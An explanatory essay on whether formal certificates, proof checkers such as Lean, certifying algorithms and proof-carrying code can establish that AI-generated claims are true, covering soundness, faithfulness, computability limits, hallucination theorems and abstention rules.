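# Can formal certificates establish that AI-generated claims are true without checking each claim?

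## What a certificate is and what it guarantees

A certificate is data that accompanies an output and lets a simple program establish a stated property of that output. Programmers have long used certificates to guard against bugs in complicated software. Certificates are also useful for AI systems, which make claims faster than people can check them. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once, about 45% of them with some code for a proof-checking program, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog. By mid-November three papers had been retracted because of a sign error, and none of the three came with such code. Whether the code makes the papers that include it safe to believe depends on what a checking program guarantees.

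### A number and its factors

Suppose an AI system answers that 8051 is composite, meaning that it is the product of two smaller whole numbers, and supplies the factors 83 and 97. Multiplying them gives 8051, which proves the claim whether the system found the factors with a clever algorithm, by trying every prime in turn, or by a lucky guess.

The *claim* here is the sentence "8051 is composite", which the system asserts in ordinary language. The *formal statement* expresses it in a language with exact rules and meaning: there are whole numbers a and b, both greater than 1, such that a × b = 8051. The pair (83, 97) is the *certificate*, and it is also a *witness* because it settles the matter directly. The *checker* is the program that takes the number and the pair, confirms that both factors exceed 1, multiplies them and accepts if the product matches the number. *Certifying Algorithms*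 (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010), a survey of algorithms that output such evidence with every answer, points out that users don't need to understand the algorithm as long as they understand why the certificate proves the answer.

A checker has *soundness* if it never accepts a certificate for a false formal statement. It has *completeness* if every true formal statement of the kind in question has a certificate that it accepts. The factor checker has both, since a composite number has a pair of smaller factors by definition and a prime number has none. Someone who holds an accepted certificate needs only soundness. As McConnell and colleagues note, the user need not know that a certificate always exists, or why. Completeness matters more to whoever has to produce the certificate, but it doesn't guarantee that they can find one. A number with several hundred digits may have two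 large factors that nobody can find. A rejected certificate also doesn't show that the claim is false. If the system had offered 83 × 96, the checker would have rejected it even though 8051 is composite.

If the claim is instead that 8053 is prime, no pair of numbers can serve as a witness. One can check that none of the 24 primes up to 89 divides 8053, but this shows that 8053 is prime only when combined with the general fact that every composite number has a prime factor no larger than its square root (here a little under 90). The certificate therefore has to contain a proof.

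### Proofs, rules and truth

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as a mathematical proof that has been checked exhaustively, in practice by a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In the simplest textbook form, it is a list of formulas, each of which is either a *premise*, which the proof takes as given, or the result of applying a permitted rule to earlier formulas. One such rule derives "B" from "A" and "if A then B". A program can apply this rule by comparing strings of symbols, without any information about what A and B mean.

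Logicians call this side of the subject *syntax*. They write Γ ⊢ φ when the rules allow a proof of the formula φ from the set of premises Γ.

*Semantics* deals with truth. A formula is true or false only relative to a *model*, which specifies what its symbols refer to. For example, "for every x there is a y smaller than x" is true if x and y range over all the integers, but false if they range over only those from 0 upwards. Logicians write Γ ⊨ φ when φ is true in every model in which all the premises in Γ are true. This makes precise the everyday idea that a conclusion follows from premises when, by logic alone, it must be true if they all are (*Logical Consequence*, Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

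A reader of a proof wants to know that the conclusion is true in every model where the premises are true (Γ ⊨ φ). A program can only check that the conclusion follows from the premises by the rules (Γ ⊢ φ), because there are generally infinitely many models and no program can go through them all. A *soundness theorem* states that if Γ ⊢ φ, then Γ ⊨ φ. In the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic*, "no deduction takes one from true premises to a false conclusion". Logicians prove this by checking each rule. For example, if "A" and "if A then B" are both true in some model, then "B" is true in that model too, so the rule that infers "B" from them preserves truth. If every rule does, so does a proof of any length, because each line is true if the lines before it are.

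*What is a Formal Proof?* (2016), an essay on the mathematics blog n-Category Café, treats a soundness theorem as the one thing a notion of formal proof can't do without, because otherwise a formal proof would only be a fact about symbols. If a formal system derives a conclusion from two hypotheses, and we know from outside the system that both are true, soundness should let us take the conclusion as true outside the system as well.

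A logic is complete if the converse holds, meaning that Γ ⊢ φ whenever Γ ⊨ φ. Standard first-order logic is complete. Truth in one particular model, such as the whole numbers, is harder to capture, and Kurt Gödel and Alfred Tarski proved limits on how much of it a formal system can capture.

### Lean, Mathlib and the kernel

Lean, which Leo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft, is a programming language and a *proof assistant*, that is, software in which people write definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language and have them checked. It is not the only one, but it is the most popular among mathematicians, as Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, remarks. The claim about 8051 looks like this in Lean:

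```
example : ∃ a b : Nat, 1 < a ∧ 1 < b ∧ a * b = 8051 :=
  ⟨83, 97, by decide⟩
```

The first line, up to the sign `:=`, formally states that there exist natural numbers a and b, each greater than 1, whose product is 8051. The second line is the proof, which supplies the witness and an instruction, `by decide`, to work out the arithmetic. Replacing 97 with 96 would not affect the statement, but Lean would reject the proof.

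Most mathematics needs many more definitions than this. Lean users take them from Mathlib, a shared library that Mario Carneiro and Johannes Hölzl started in 2017. According to Hales, it contains nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions from more than 700 contributors. Human experts review what goes into it, so the Xena post treats its definitions as more trustworthy than a batch of new AI-written ones.

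Lean's *kernel* is the small part that checks every proof step. According to the Lean Language Reference, it does nothing else, so a bug in a proof-search tool can't make Lean unsound. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, lecture notes from MIT, say the kernel has roughly 8,000 lines of code. They compare a Lean proof to a certificate in cryptography, where a small trusted checker verifies the result of a search that nobody has to trust. A person, a program or a language model can do the search, and the method can be arbitrarily complicated and unreliable.

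Lean's kernel works on syntax, so Lean too needs a separate argument that the statements it proves are true. Its logic is a form of type theory, in which every expression has a type and a proof is an expression whose type is the statement it proves. Hales cites a 1997 paper by B. Werner that translates ordinary set theory into a type theory of this family and a version of that type theory back into set theory, with some added axioms about very large infinite sets. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner 2026) describes an attempt to build such an argument into a checker. Breitner let each Lean expression e stand for a set, [e]. Whenever his checker concluded that e had type t, it also had to prove that [e] was a member of the set [t], and whenever it simplified e to e′, it had to prove that [e] and [e′] were the same set. He abandoned this checker because it was too slow for practical use. His later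 checker, con-leche, instead comes with a single proof that it never accepts a proof of a false statement, which covers the checking program as well as the logic it implements.

Even so, accepting a certificate always requires trusting something. A certificate's *trusted base* is everything that must be right for its acceptance to mean what people take it to mean. For the factors of 8051, it consists of a few lines of arithmetic and the computer that runs them. *Trust*, a guide to what Lean users rely on, lists the trusted base of a Lean proof as the logic's soundness, the checker, the compiler or interpreter for the language the checker is written in, and the underlying hardware and operating system, but not the AI system that wrote the proof.

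### From an accepted certificate to a true claim

An accepted certificate establishes that a claim is true only if three conditions hold: the formal statement means the same as the claim, the proof establishes the formal statement, and the premises are true. If any of these conditions fails, the claim can be false even though the certificate was accepted.

*Faithfulness* is agreement in meaning between a claim and its formal statement. Suppose a formal statement of compositeness omits the requirement that both factors exceed 1. Then 1 × 8053 certifies that 8053 is composite. The multiplication is correct and the checker works properly, but 8053 is prime. Other mismatches are much more obvious. According to the Xena post, about 38 of the roughly 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code have code that does not even state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did.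 Freer and Subramanian call the danger of a mismatch "specification risk" and leave it to the human reader, since Lean cannot determine what anyone meant.

An accepted proof doesn't guarantee its formal statement if the checker is faulty. For example, a factor checker that kept only the last four digits of a product would accept 7 × 2579 as a factorization of the prime 8053, because the true product is 18053. Real proof-checking kernels have had faults too, which is why Lean's developers recommend running several independent checkers on the same proof.

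A certificate takes its premises as given. Suppose an AI system reads the order number on a scanned form as 8051, reports that the number is composite, and attaches 83 × 97 as the certificate. If the number on the form is really 8053, which is prime, the arithmetic is still right but the claim about the form is false. In Lean, the premises are axioms. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, names three standard ones, and if a proof uses any other, the theorem holds only relative to that added axiom. If the premises contradict one another, every formula follows from them, so an accepted proof is not evidence of anything.

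*How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* (Pollack, 1997) distinguishes whether a supposed proof is a derivation in the formal system from whether it proves the claimed theorem. Checking both is nearly enough for pure mathematics, because the axioms are few and most mathematicians accept them. But for a claim about a form, a patient or a bridge, many of the possible errors are in the premises, which a proof checker can't check against the facts.

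The largest recent case is an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The mathematician Levent Alpöge released it on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain and use the software, certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They could do this without reading the whole proof because the formal statement was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's library proved exactly that statement. Several checkers then accepted the proof, including con-leche and another, con-ron, whose own soundness has been formally proved relative to set theory. According to the Lean Language Reference, one of the comparison tools, comparator, also rejects any axiom outside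 a permitted list, so the proof's premises, to the extent that mathematics has any, are checked too.

### Two meanings of "without checking each claim"

"Without checking each claim" can mean that a short check replaces the original work. Every claim is still checked, but by a program. Finding that 83 divides 8051 takes 23 divisions if the primes are tried in order, while confirming it takes one multiplication, and the difference becomes enormous for larger numbers. *Certificates in AI* (Barrett, Henzinger and Seshia, 2026) uses the term "certifiable machine learning" for AI systems that supply a certificate of this kind with each result. The check itself can take a lot of computing. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he ran out of memory and could compile the code only on a borrowed machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes. A certificate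 reliably removes the need for expert judgement about each step, but it may not save computing time.

In its other sense, the phrase means that one proof covers every claim of a kind in advance. Freer and Subramanian give a small example, a program that decides whether to grant access by reading a list of verdicts, each "allow" or "deny". The program denies access if the list is empty or the first verdict is "deny". If the first verdict is "allow", it drops that verdict and repeats the process on the rest. The theorem is that any list containing a "deny" leads to denial. The proof is by induction on the number of verdicts before that "deny". If there are none, the program denies access immediately. Otherwise, the first verdict is either "deny", so the program denies access, or "allow", which leaves a shorter list that the previous case already covers. The proof covers infinitely many lists,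 so nobody needs to test the property on any of them.

The same example shows how narrow such a guarantee can be. The program works through a list of only "allow" verdicts until it reaches the empty list, for which it denies access. As defined, it therefore never grants access. The theorem is still true and its proof is correct, because the theorem covers only lists that contain a "deny".

A verified checker such as con-leche combines the two meanings. One theorem, proved once, covers every proof the checker will ever accept, and each proof it accepts serves as a certificate for its own statement. McConnell and colleagues recommended this division of labour in 2010 because it may be feasible to prove a simple checker correct even when this is not feasible for the complicated program that produces the answers. A large language model is about as complicated as such programs get. Nobody has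 a theorem that covers everything it might assert, so the general guarantee has to cover the checker, and the model has to supply a certificate for each claim.

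## Deciding whether a claim can be certified at all

A model can supply a certificate for a claim only if some certificate could settle it. One way to tell is to ask what a person would have to examine to check the claim: definitions alone, a calculation, a program's code, a text, or the world. The table sorts claims by the answer. For claims further down, more of the possible errors are in the premises.

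| Kind of claim | Example | What a certificate could contain | What it would take as given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical statement | "8053 is prime" | A witness or a proof | The axioms |
| Result of a computation | "These invoices add up to $41,200" | The steps, or evidence that allows a shorter check | The input data and the choice of calculation |
| Property of a program | "This function always returns a sorted list" | A proof that the code meets a specification | The specification, the rules of the programming language, the compiler and the hardware |
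| Content of a source | "The contract requires 30 days' notice" | The passage, and the steps from it to the answer | That the source is genuine and complete, and that the formal reading of it is right |
| State of the world | "This bridge can carry 40 tonnes" | Measurements or records, and a derivation from them | That the records are accurate and the model fits the bridge |
| Forecast or judgement | "Sales will rise next year"; "The minister acted corruptly" | A derivation from a stated model or standard | The model or the standard |

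Many sentences mix these kinds of claim. "The trial report shows that the drug halves the risk of stroke" combines the number of strokes in each group (the content of a source), a ratio (a computation) and a claim that the drug caused the difference (the state of the world). A certificate could settle the first two and leave the third open, so the sentence needs to be split into separate claims before anyone looks for one.

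Claims about the world also have to be definite. "Unemployment fell last year" may be true of one country or measure and false of another. *SoK* (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026), a survey of formal methods in fact-checking, lists the quantifier, time interval, population, measure and data revision among the details that make a claim checkable. None of the 121 works it reviews formally specifies how to put a claim into checkable form, and at least one fact-checkers' rating scale includes the verdict "uncheckable".

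A certificate for a forecast can only show that the forecast follows from a model and past data, since it can't contain the outcome. Similarly, a certificate for a judgement can show that the verdict follows from applying a standard to the evidence, but not that the standard is the right one.

### Easy to show, hard to rule out

Even in mathematics, a claim may have a short certificate while its opposite has no known short one. Suppose the claim is that some round trip on a map of towns and roads visits every town exactly once (a *Hamiltonian cycle*). A list of the towns in the order visited certifies the claim, because a checker only has to confirm that each town appears once and that a road joins each to the next. No single list can show that such a trip doesn't exist. With 20 towns there are about 6 × 10^16 possible round trips, and a certificate that went through them one by one would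 have to identify a missing road in each. Better methods shorten the work, but nobody knows one that keeps the certificate short for every map.

Computer scientists classify yes-or-no problems by this difference. A problem is in the class *NP* if every "yes" answer has a certificate that a program can check quickly, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question. It is in *coNP* if every "no" answer has such a certificate. The round-trip problem is in NP. If it were also in coNP, every problem in NP would be too, because each one can be translated into a question about round trips on some map. Most computer scientists expect that some problems in NP are not in coNP.

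Individual "no" answers can still be easy to certify. If some town has only one road, no round trip can pass through it, so naming that town is enough. In other problems, both answers always have short certificates. Primality is one example, because Vaughan Pratt showed in 1975 that every prime has a short certificate, which removes the need for a long search for divisors. For 8053, the certificate consists of the number 2 and the factorization 8052 = 2 × 2 × 3 × 11 × 61. The checker confirms that 2^8052 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 8053, and that 2^(8052/2), 2^(8052/3), 2^(8052/11) and 2^(8052/61) do not. By a theorem of number theory, this is possible only if 8053 is prime.

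Two AI-generated claims that sound alike can require very different certificates. A system can show that a program crashes by attaching an input that causes the crash, but it needs a proof that covers every input to show that the program never crashes.

### What Gödel, Tarski and Rice rule out

Length is the only obstacle in the round-trip problem, because a complete search always ends and its record is a certificate of sorts. Other statements have no proof of any length in a given formal system. Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, as stated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, applies to any consistent formal system that can carry out a certain amount of elementary arithmetic and whose axioms a program can recognise. Every such system's language contains statements that the system can neither prove nor disprove.

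Gödel gave every formula and every proof a code number, which turns "F has a proof of formula number x" into a statement of arithmetic. He then needed a sentence that refers to itself. According to the self-referential lemma in the MIT lecture notes *Gödel’s First Incompleteness Theorem*, for any formula R(x) there is a sentence N that basic arithmetic proves equivalent to R applied to N's own number. The lecturer verifies that N works but doesn't satisfactorily explain how anyone would find it.

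Let R(x) mean "F has no proof of formula number x". The lemma gives a sentence G that is true exactly if F has no proof of G. If F proved G, it would also prove that this proof exists, since a proof can be checked by calculation. F would then prove both G and its negation, which would make it inconsistent. So if F is consistent, it has no proof of G, and G is true. If F proves no falsehoods, it doesn't prove the negation of G either. J. Barkley Rosser later changed the sentence so that consistency alone is enough to show that F proves neither the sentence nor its negation.

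Anyone who accepts that F is consistent can still certify G by adding that consistency as a premise and following the reasoning above. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a common misunderstanding to think that G is unprovable in an absolute sense. This limit seldom matters in practice, because standard set theory is more than enough for all ordinary mathematics. The theorem also doesn't apply to some useful subjects. The arithmetic of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication, the algebra of the real numbers, and Euclidean geometry all have formal versions in which a program can determine whether any statement is true.

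By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, such a system F can't prove its own consistency. A proof that a checker for F never accepts a false statement would imply that F is consistent, so the proof has to assume something that F can't prove.

Alfred Tarski's *undefinability theorem*, which concerns truth rather than proof, states that no formula T(x) in the language of arithmetic holds for exactly the code numbers of the true sentences of arithmetic. If one did, the self-referential lemma applied to "not T(x)" would give a sentence L that is true exactly if T doesn't hold for its number, and so exactly if L is not true, which is a contradiction. Any test a program can carry out can be expressed as a formula of arithmetic, so no program can test arithmetical sentences for truth in general. Arithmetical truth can still be defined in a richer language, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's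 *The Semantic Theory of Truth* calls a metalanguage. Certifying a single sentence doesn't require a general definition of truth, since a proof that 8051 is composite shows that "8051 is composite" is true.

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, concerns properties of what a program computes, not how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can decide correctly in every case which have it. The proof builds on Alan Turing's discovery that no program can always tell whether another will ever stop. If one could, a programmer could use it to write a program that takes any program's code, predicts whether that program stops when run on its own code, and does the opposite. When run on its own code, the new program would stop if and only if it didn't stop, which is a contradiction.

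Suppose a program D could always determine whether a program sorts lists correctly. To find out whether some program M ever stops, write a new program that first runs M, ignores the result, and then sorts its input list. The new program sorts correctly if M stops, and otherwise it never returns anything. Running D on the new program would therefore determine whether M stops. No program can do this for every M, so D cannot exist.

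These theorems rule out a complete mechanical test, but a particular claim can still have a sound certificate. For statements of arithmetic, no checker can be both sound and complete. If one were, a program could settle any statement by trying all possible certificates for it and its negation until the checker accepted one, and this would also settle whether any given program stops. But a checker can be sound without being complete, and the theorems give no reason to doubt the certificates it accepts. For example, Freer and Subramanian proved that their access-control program has a property of the kind that Rice's theorem covers. The theorem also doesn't account for programmers' freedom to write code with a proof in mind and discard any version they can't prove correct.

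### Facts that follow no pattern

A program can find a wrong sum by applying the rules of arithmetic, but no such rule separates the sentence that gives a person's correct birthday from the 364 that give wrong ones. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

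A *hallucination* is a plausible but false statement that a model generates. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved that calibrated models must hallucinate about arbitrary facts, such as who ate what for lunch on which day, even if their training text contains no errors. A model is *calibrated* if the statements it generates with a given probability also occur, on average, with that probability in the kind of text it learned from. Training a model to predict text pushes it towards calibration. The proof also assumes that the training text gives no clue to which of the statements missing from it are true.

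Suppose the training text consists of a million posts about lunches, and half of them report a fact that appears only once. By a standard statistical estimate, about half of all future posts will then report facts that are not in the training text. A calibrated model must also produce statements from outside the training text about half the time. Because it can't tell the true ones from the false ones, and the false ones are vastly more numerous, nearly all of these statements will be false. In the simplest version of the theorem, the following holds with a probability of at least 99%, where n is the number of training documents:

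hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts ÷ number of possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

With a million documents, the last term is 0.007, and the term before it is tiny for facts such as what someone ate for lunch. A calibrated model would therefore hallucinate in nearly half of its statements about such facts.

Kalai and Vempala stress that this doesn't make hallucination inevitable. Their argument gives no reason for a model to make errors in arithmetic or on facts that the training text repeats many times, and further training can reduce hallucination at the expense of calibration. Kalai and colleagues extend the result to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". They also describe a system that never hallucinates. It combines a calculator with a database of questions and answers, and replies "I don't know" to everything else.

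Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that under similar assumptions, a model that states things outside its training text hallucinates with high probability, whether or not it is calibrated. More training text alone doesn't prevent this. They point out that "fact" in this framework means only a statement that the source of the training text could produce, so the theorems don't deal with truth in the ordinary sense.

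All these results assume that the model has only its training text. A certificate can add evidence from outside that text, such as an entry in a register of births. The entry singles out one of 365 possible dates, which the form of the sentence can't do, and the claim is then as reliable as the register.

### Learning to detect false output

An alternative to certificates is to train a detector on true statements and have it judge a model's output. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, studied when this can work. Their setting has a list of possible worlds, each with a set of true statements. An adversary secretly picks one world and presents its true statements one at a time, in any order, so that every one eventually appears. The detector can check whether a given statement is true in a given possible world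 and whether the language model would produce it. After each example, it guesses whether everything the model produces is true in the chosen world. It succeeds if its guesses are all correct from some point on.

There is a proof that a detector can succeed for a list of possible worlds if and only if a learner could work out from the same examples which world is the actual one. Learning theorists have known since the work of E. Mark Gold in the 1960s and Dana Angluin in 1980 that no learner can do this for most lists.

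An example adapted from Gold's argument shows why. Suppose a model asserts every statement in the series "the lamp works on day 1", "the lamp works on day 2", and so on. In one possible world the lamp works forever, and in each of the others it fails for good after a particular day. The adversary repeats "the lamp works on day 1" until the detector guesses that the model hallucinates, which it must eventually do because the lamp may have failed after day 1. The adversary then presents the statement for day 2 until the detector makes the same guess again, then the one for day 3, and so on. Every day eventually appears, so the lamp works forever and the model is right, but the detector guesses infinitely often that it hallucinates.

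Labelled false examples make detection possible for any list of worlds. If the adversary has to present every statement, true or false, with a correct label, the detector only has to check whether the model would produce any of the statements labelled false so far. In the example, if the lamp fails after day 10, "the lamp works on day 11" will eventually appear with the label "false", and the detector will catch a model that would produce it.

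Even then, the detector can certify only that a model hallucinates, by pointing to a labelled false statement that the model produced. A verdict that the model doesn't hallucinate means only that no such statement has turned up yet, and the detector cannot determine when it has seen enough. The theorem also doesn't help with a new claim that nobody has labelled, which is the case where a user most needs help.

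Producing true statements is easier in this setting than detecting false ones. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proved in 2024 that, for any list of worlds with infinitely many true statements each, some algorithm that sees only true examples makes finitely many errors and from then on produces only new true statements. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) builds on this theorem. The theorem doesn't contradict Kalai and Vempala, whose models must match the frequencies of their source after a fixed amount of training, because Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm has unlimited time and may choose what to produce. But a user can't tell whether the algorithm has already made its last error, so the theorem is no reason to believe a particular statement.

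### Asserting only what has a certificate

If neither the form of a sentence nor a trained detector can establish that it is true, a system could hold back every claim for which it has no certificate. In *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act*, Jülich (2026) proposes that, on high-stakes subjects such as law, health and politics, a system may assert or deny a claim only if it can present a certificate that an auditor can check and the public can contest. Otherwise, the system must answer "Undetermined" and give the reason.

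Jülich's example is a fictional cabinet secretary who leases oil reserves to companies rumoured to have paid him. The standard for "serious corruption" requires, among other things, a benefit of at least $500,000 and an official finding that he received it in exchange for favourable leases. At first there is no such finding, and the records show only that the payments were worth between $300,000 and $800,000, so the system returns "Undetermined". Later a congressional committee finds that there was an exchange, and new records put the value between $760,000 and $840,000. The system then outputs the claim that the secretary's conduct meets the standard. The certificate takes the $500,000 threshold and the committee's honesty as given. If the companies controlled the committee, its false finding could still pass the check.

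Denial is harder, much as it is for round trips. To deny the charge, the system needs a certificate that excludes every payment and official act the question covers. Finding no corrupt payment, or ruling out every payment on record, isn't enough because there might be others.

Jülich proves that "Undetermined" is an unavoidable answer for many kinds of question. A system that always answered yes or no with a sound certificate would decide every question in its scope. Where no procedure can do this, the system must sometimes abstain or give up sound certificates. Rice's theorem shows that no procedure can do this for properties of programs if the scope includes all programs.

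The rule withholds some true claims, a problem that Jülich discusses but doesn't measure. A benefits office may face a legal deadline while the system still answers "Undetermined", and a named person may look guilty because the answer never changes. Groups with poor records may get this answer more often than others. A low abstention rate isn't necessarily a good sign either, because an operator can lower it by declaring hard questions out of scope. *Coverage*, the share of a system's claims that receive a certificate, is therefore informative only if the count includes the questions that the system turned away.

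The rule would have held back at least the roughly 400 of OpenAI's 722 mathematics papers that came without any Lean code, including the three that were retracted. If only those three were false, the rule would have withheld about 130 sound papers for each false one, which is worthwhile only if a false paper does more than 130 times as much harm as a sound one does good. Three is surely an undercount, since few people can have read 400 new papers closely in that time. If 40 were false, the ratio would fall to about 9. Kalai and colleagues suggest the same ratio for tests in which a model should answer only if it is more than 90% confident, so that a wrong answer loses nine points and a right one earns one. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined give no credit for "I don't know".

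Mathematics is also the most favourable case, because its claims need few premises. Coverage would be lower for most other subjects, and in the extreme the rule produces something like the calculator with a database, which is never wrong but answers few questions.

A milder rule would let a system state a claim without a certificate as long as it marks the claim as uncertified. Jülich rejects this for public verdicts because people can take even "it is likely that he was corrupt" as a verdict. That is a good reason for silence about a named person's guilt but a weak one for silence in a mathematics paper. Readers of mathematics papers are used to conjectures, and they lose more from not seeing a sound argument than from seeing one they still have to check.

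## Choosing between a certificate for each output and one guarantee for all

If a property can be stated formally, developers can ensure that an AI system's outputs have it in three ways, none of which requires checking the outputs by hand. They can prove once that the *generator*, the program that produces the outputs, only produces outputs with the property. They can leave the generator unverified and have a checker examine a certificate that comes with each output. Or they can restrict outputs to a form whose rules guarantee the property, whatever the generator puts into it. Nobody can prove that a general language model is truthful, and no rule about the form of its sentences can exclude all the false ones, so each of its claims needs a certificate. The other two methods work well for simpler programs and properties.

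### Proving the generator correct

Once a generator has been proved correct, its outputs need no further checks, but the proof takes a lot of work. *Program Correctness through Self-Certification*, an article about programs that justify their own results, gives the example of a 1,000-line compiler optimization whose proof took 10,000 lines in the proof assistant Coq and more than a year of an expert's work. AI systems can now write far longer proofs. But a proof applies to one version of a program, and a language model becomes a different program every time its developers retrain it, so each version would need a new proof.

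The proof also has to be about the program itself, not just the method it uses. In 1991 the software library LEDA gained a program that tests whether a network is *planar*, meaning it can be drawn on paper without any lines crossing. The program implemented a well-known, correct algorithm. Two years later, as McConnell and colleagues recount, a researcher sent LEDA's developers, Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher, a drawing with no crossing lines of a network that the program had declared non-planar. They needed some days to find the programming error. A formal proof about the code would have exposed it, but such a proof still relies on the compiler and the hardware, and testers have found faults even in verified software.

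Mehlhorn and Näher concluded instead that a program should justify each answer in a way its user can easily check, and they rewrote much of the library to do this.

### Certifying each answer

McConnell and colleagues call an algorithm *certifying* if it produces a certificate with every answer. Euclid's ancient method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers needs only a small change to become certifying. For 1071 and 462, it divides the larger number by the smaller, then divides each divisor by the remainder it left:

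1071 = 2 × 462 + 147

462 = 3 × 147 + 21

147 = 7 × 21

The last nonzero remainder is 21, which is the answer. The certifying version also records how to build each remainder from the two original numbers. The first line gives 147 = 1071 − 2 × 462. Substituting this into the second line gives 21 = 462 − 3 × (1071 − 2 × 462), which simplifies to the witness, 21 = 7 × 462 − 3 × 1071.

The checker confirms the equation and performs two divisions. Since 1071 = 51 × 21 and 462 = 22 × 21, the number 21 divides both. Any number d that divides both 1071 and 462 also divides 7 × 462 and 3 × 1071, and therefore their difference, which is 21. So d can't be larger than 21, and 21 is the greatest common divisor.

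The check needs both halves. The equation 42 = 14 × 462 − 6 × 1071 is correct, but 42 doesn't divide 1071. The number 7 divides both 1071 and 462, but it can't be written this way, because adding and subtracting multiples of 1071 and 462 always gives a multiple of 21.

This argument doesn't depend on Euclid's method, so it would hold even if a language model had guessed the numbers 21, 7 and −3. Only the checker therefore needs verifying. Someone has to prove once that the two divisions and the equation imply the answer for any pair of numbers, and that the checker's code performs these tests. The proof stays valid when a new model replaces the old one. The checker must get 1071 and 462 from the user rather than from the generator, which could have altered them.

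Checkers are often much shorter than the programs they check. LEDA's program for pairing up as many points of a network as possible has 280 lines, and its checker has 26. LEDA's planarity test has 900 lines, and its checkers have 130. Rizkallah reports in *A Simpl Shortest Path Checker Verification* that researchers have formally verified checkers from LEDA.

A bare "yes" or "no" can't be easier to check than to work out. If a fast checker could tell whether "planar" was the right answer for a network, we could run it on that answer and settle the question without the original program. A certificate makes checking faster by supplying extra information.

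McConnell and colleagues also proved that, in theory, certifying answers is no harder than proving the generator correct. If a deterministic program has a formal correctness proof, it can attach its code, that proof and a record of its run to each answer for a checker to verify. The program takes at most a constant factor longer, but they don't recommend the construction for practical use. Certifying an answer doesn't prove the program correct, since a program full of errors can still produce a valid certificate for a particular answer.

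A certificate for each output makes unreliable AI systems useful. Cook points out in *Automation and Validation* that an AI that is right 90% of the time could be very valuable if its users can identify the other 10%. Users can also ask again when an answer isn't certified. If each attempt failed independently, three attempts would leave only 0.1% of questions without a certified answer. In practice, an AI that fails on a hard question tends to fail on it again, so more than 0.1% would stay uncertified.

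### Certifying a program once for all its runs

When the output is itself a program, one certificate can cover every run of that program. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, applied this to packet filters, small programs that select which network messages to pass on. Filters run fastest inside the core of the operating system, where a faulty one could do great damage, so they attached a safety proof to each filter. Validating the proof took 1 to 3 milliseconds, after which the filter ran without further checks. These filters were faster than filters made safe by other methods. The main difficulty was generating the proofs.

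*Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) explains the method in detail. The recipient publishes a safety policy that specifies, for example, the memory addresses a program may read. The supplier and the recipient each derive a formula, called the *verification condition*, from the code. The supplier has to prove this formula, which implies that the code obeys the policy. For each loop in the program, the supplier also provides an *invariant*, a statement that is true every time the loop begins again.

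The recipient derives the formula from the code it received, so a proof about another program works only if it also proves that formula. Most tampering with the code or the proof leads to rejection, and any altered program that still passes is also safe. A digital signature is weaker evidence because it only identifies the supplier, and even a trusted supplier can make mistakes.

Necula's main example is a function in machine language that adds up the numbers in a list. The loop's invariant is that one register (a storage slot in the processor) holds a list and another holds an integer. The proof establishes that the function reads only permitted addresses and that, if it finishes, it returns an integer. It doesn't establish that this integer is the sum, so a function that always returned 0 would satisfy the same policy.

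### When the certificate is larger than the problem

The factors of 8051 and the equation for 21 are tiny certificates, but a proof that something doesn't exist can be enormous. *SAT solvers* are programs that look for a way to set each variable in a logical formula to true or false so that the whole formula is true. Engineers use them to verify hardware and software, and mathematicians use them to search huge numbers of cases. If a solver finds a solution, that solution is the witness, but otherwise the solver has to supply a proof that none exists.

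No values of x and y satisfy all four of the conditions "x or y", "x or not y", "not x or y" and "not x or not y". To prove this, a proof can first add the condition "x" because, if x were false, the first condition would make y true and the second would make it false. If x is true, the third condition makes y true and the fourth makes it false. The proof can therefore end by adding a condition that nothing satisfies.

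A proof in the standard format, DRAT, is a list of conditions to add or delete, ending with the addition of a condition that nothing can satisfy. The rules allow a solver to add a condition only if this can't turn a solvable formula into an unsolvable one. So if the formula at the end has no solution, neither did the one at the start. The main competitions between solvers had accepted only this format since 2014, according to *A Flexible Proof Format for SAT Solver-Elaborator Communication* (2021).

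*Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes a proof that any colouring of the whole numbers from 1 to 7825 in red and blue gives the same colour to all three members of some Pythagorean triple (three whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 5, that satisfy a² + b² = c²). A solver worked through the problem in a million cases, which took 508 days of processor time and produced 175 terabytes of proof. Converting the proof to a more detailed format took another 871 days and increased it to 389 terabytes. A formally verified checker then took 2,608 days to check it, about five times as long as the solver had taken. Confirming that the million cases covered every possibility took 12 minutes. The certificate removed the need to trust the solver but saved no computing time. The theorem also depends on whether the formula given to the solver expresses the colouring problem correctly.

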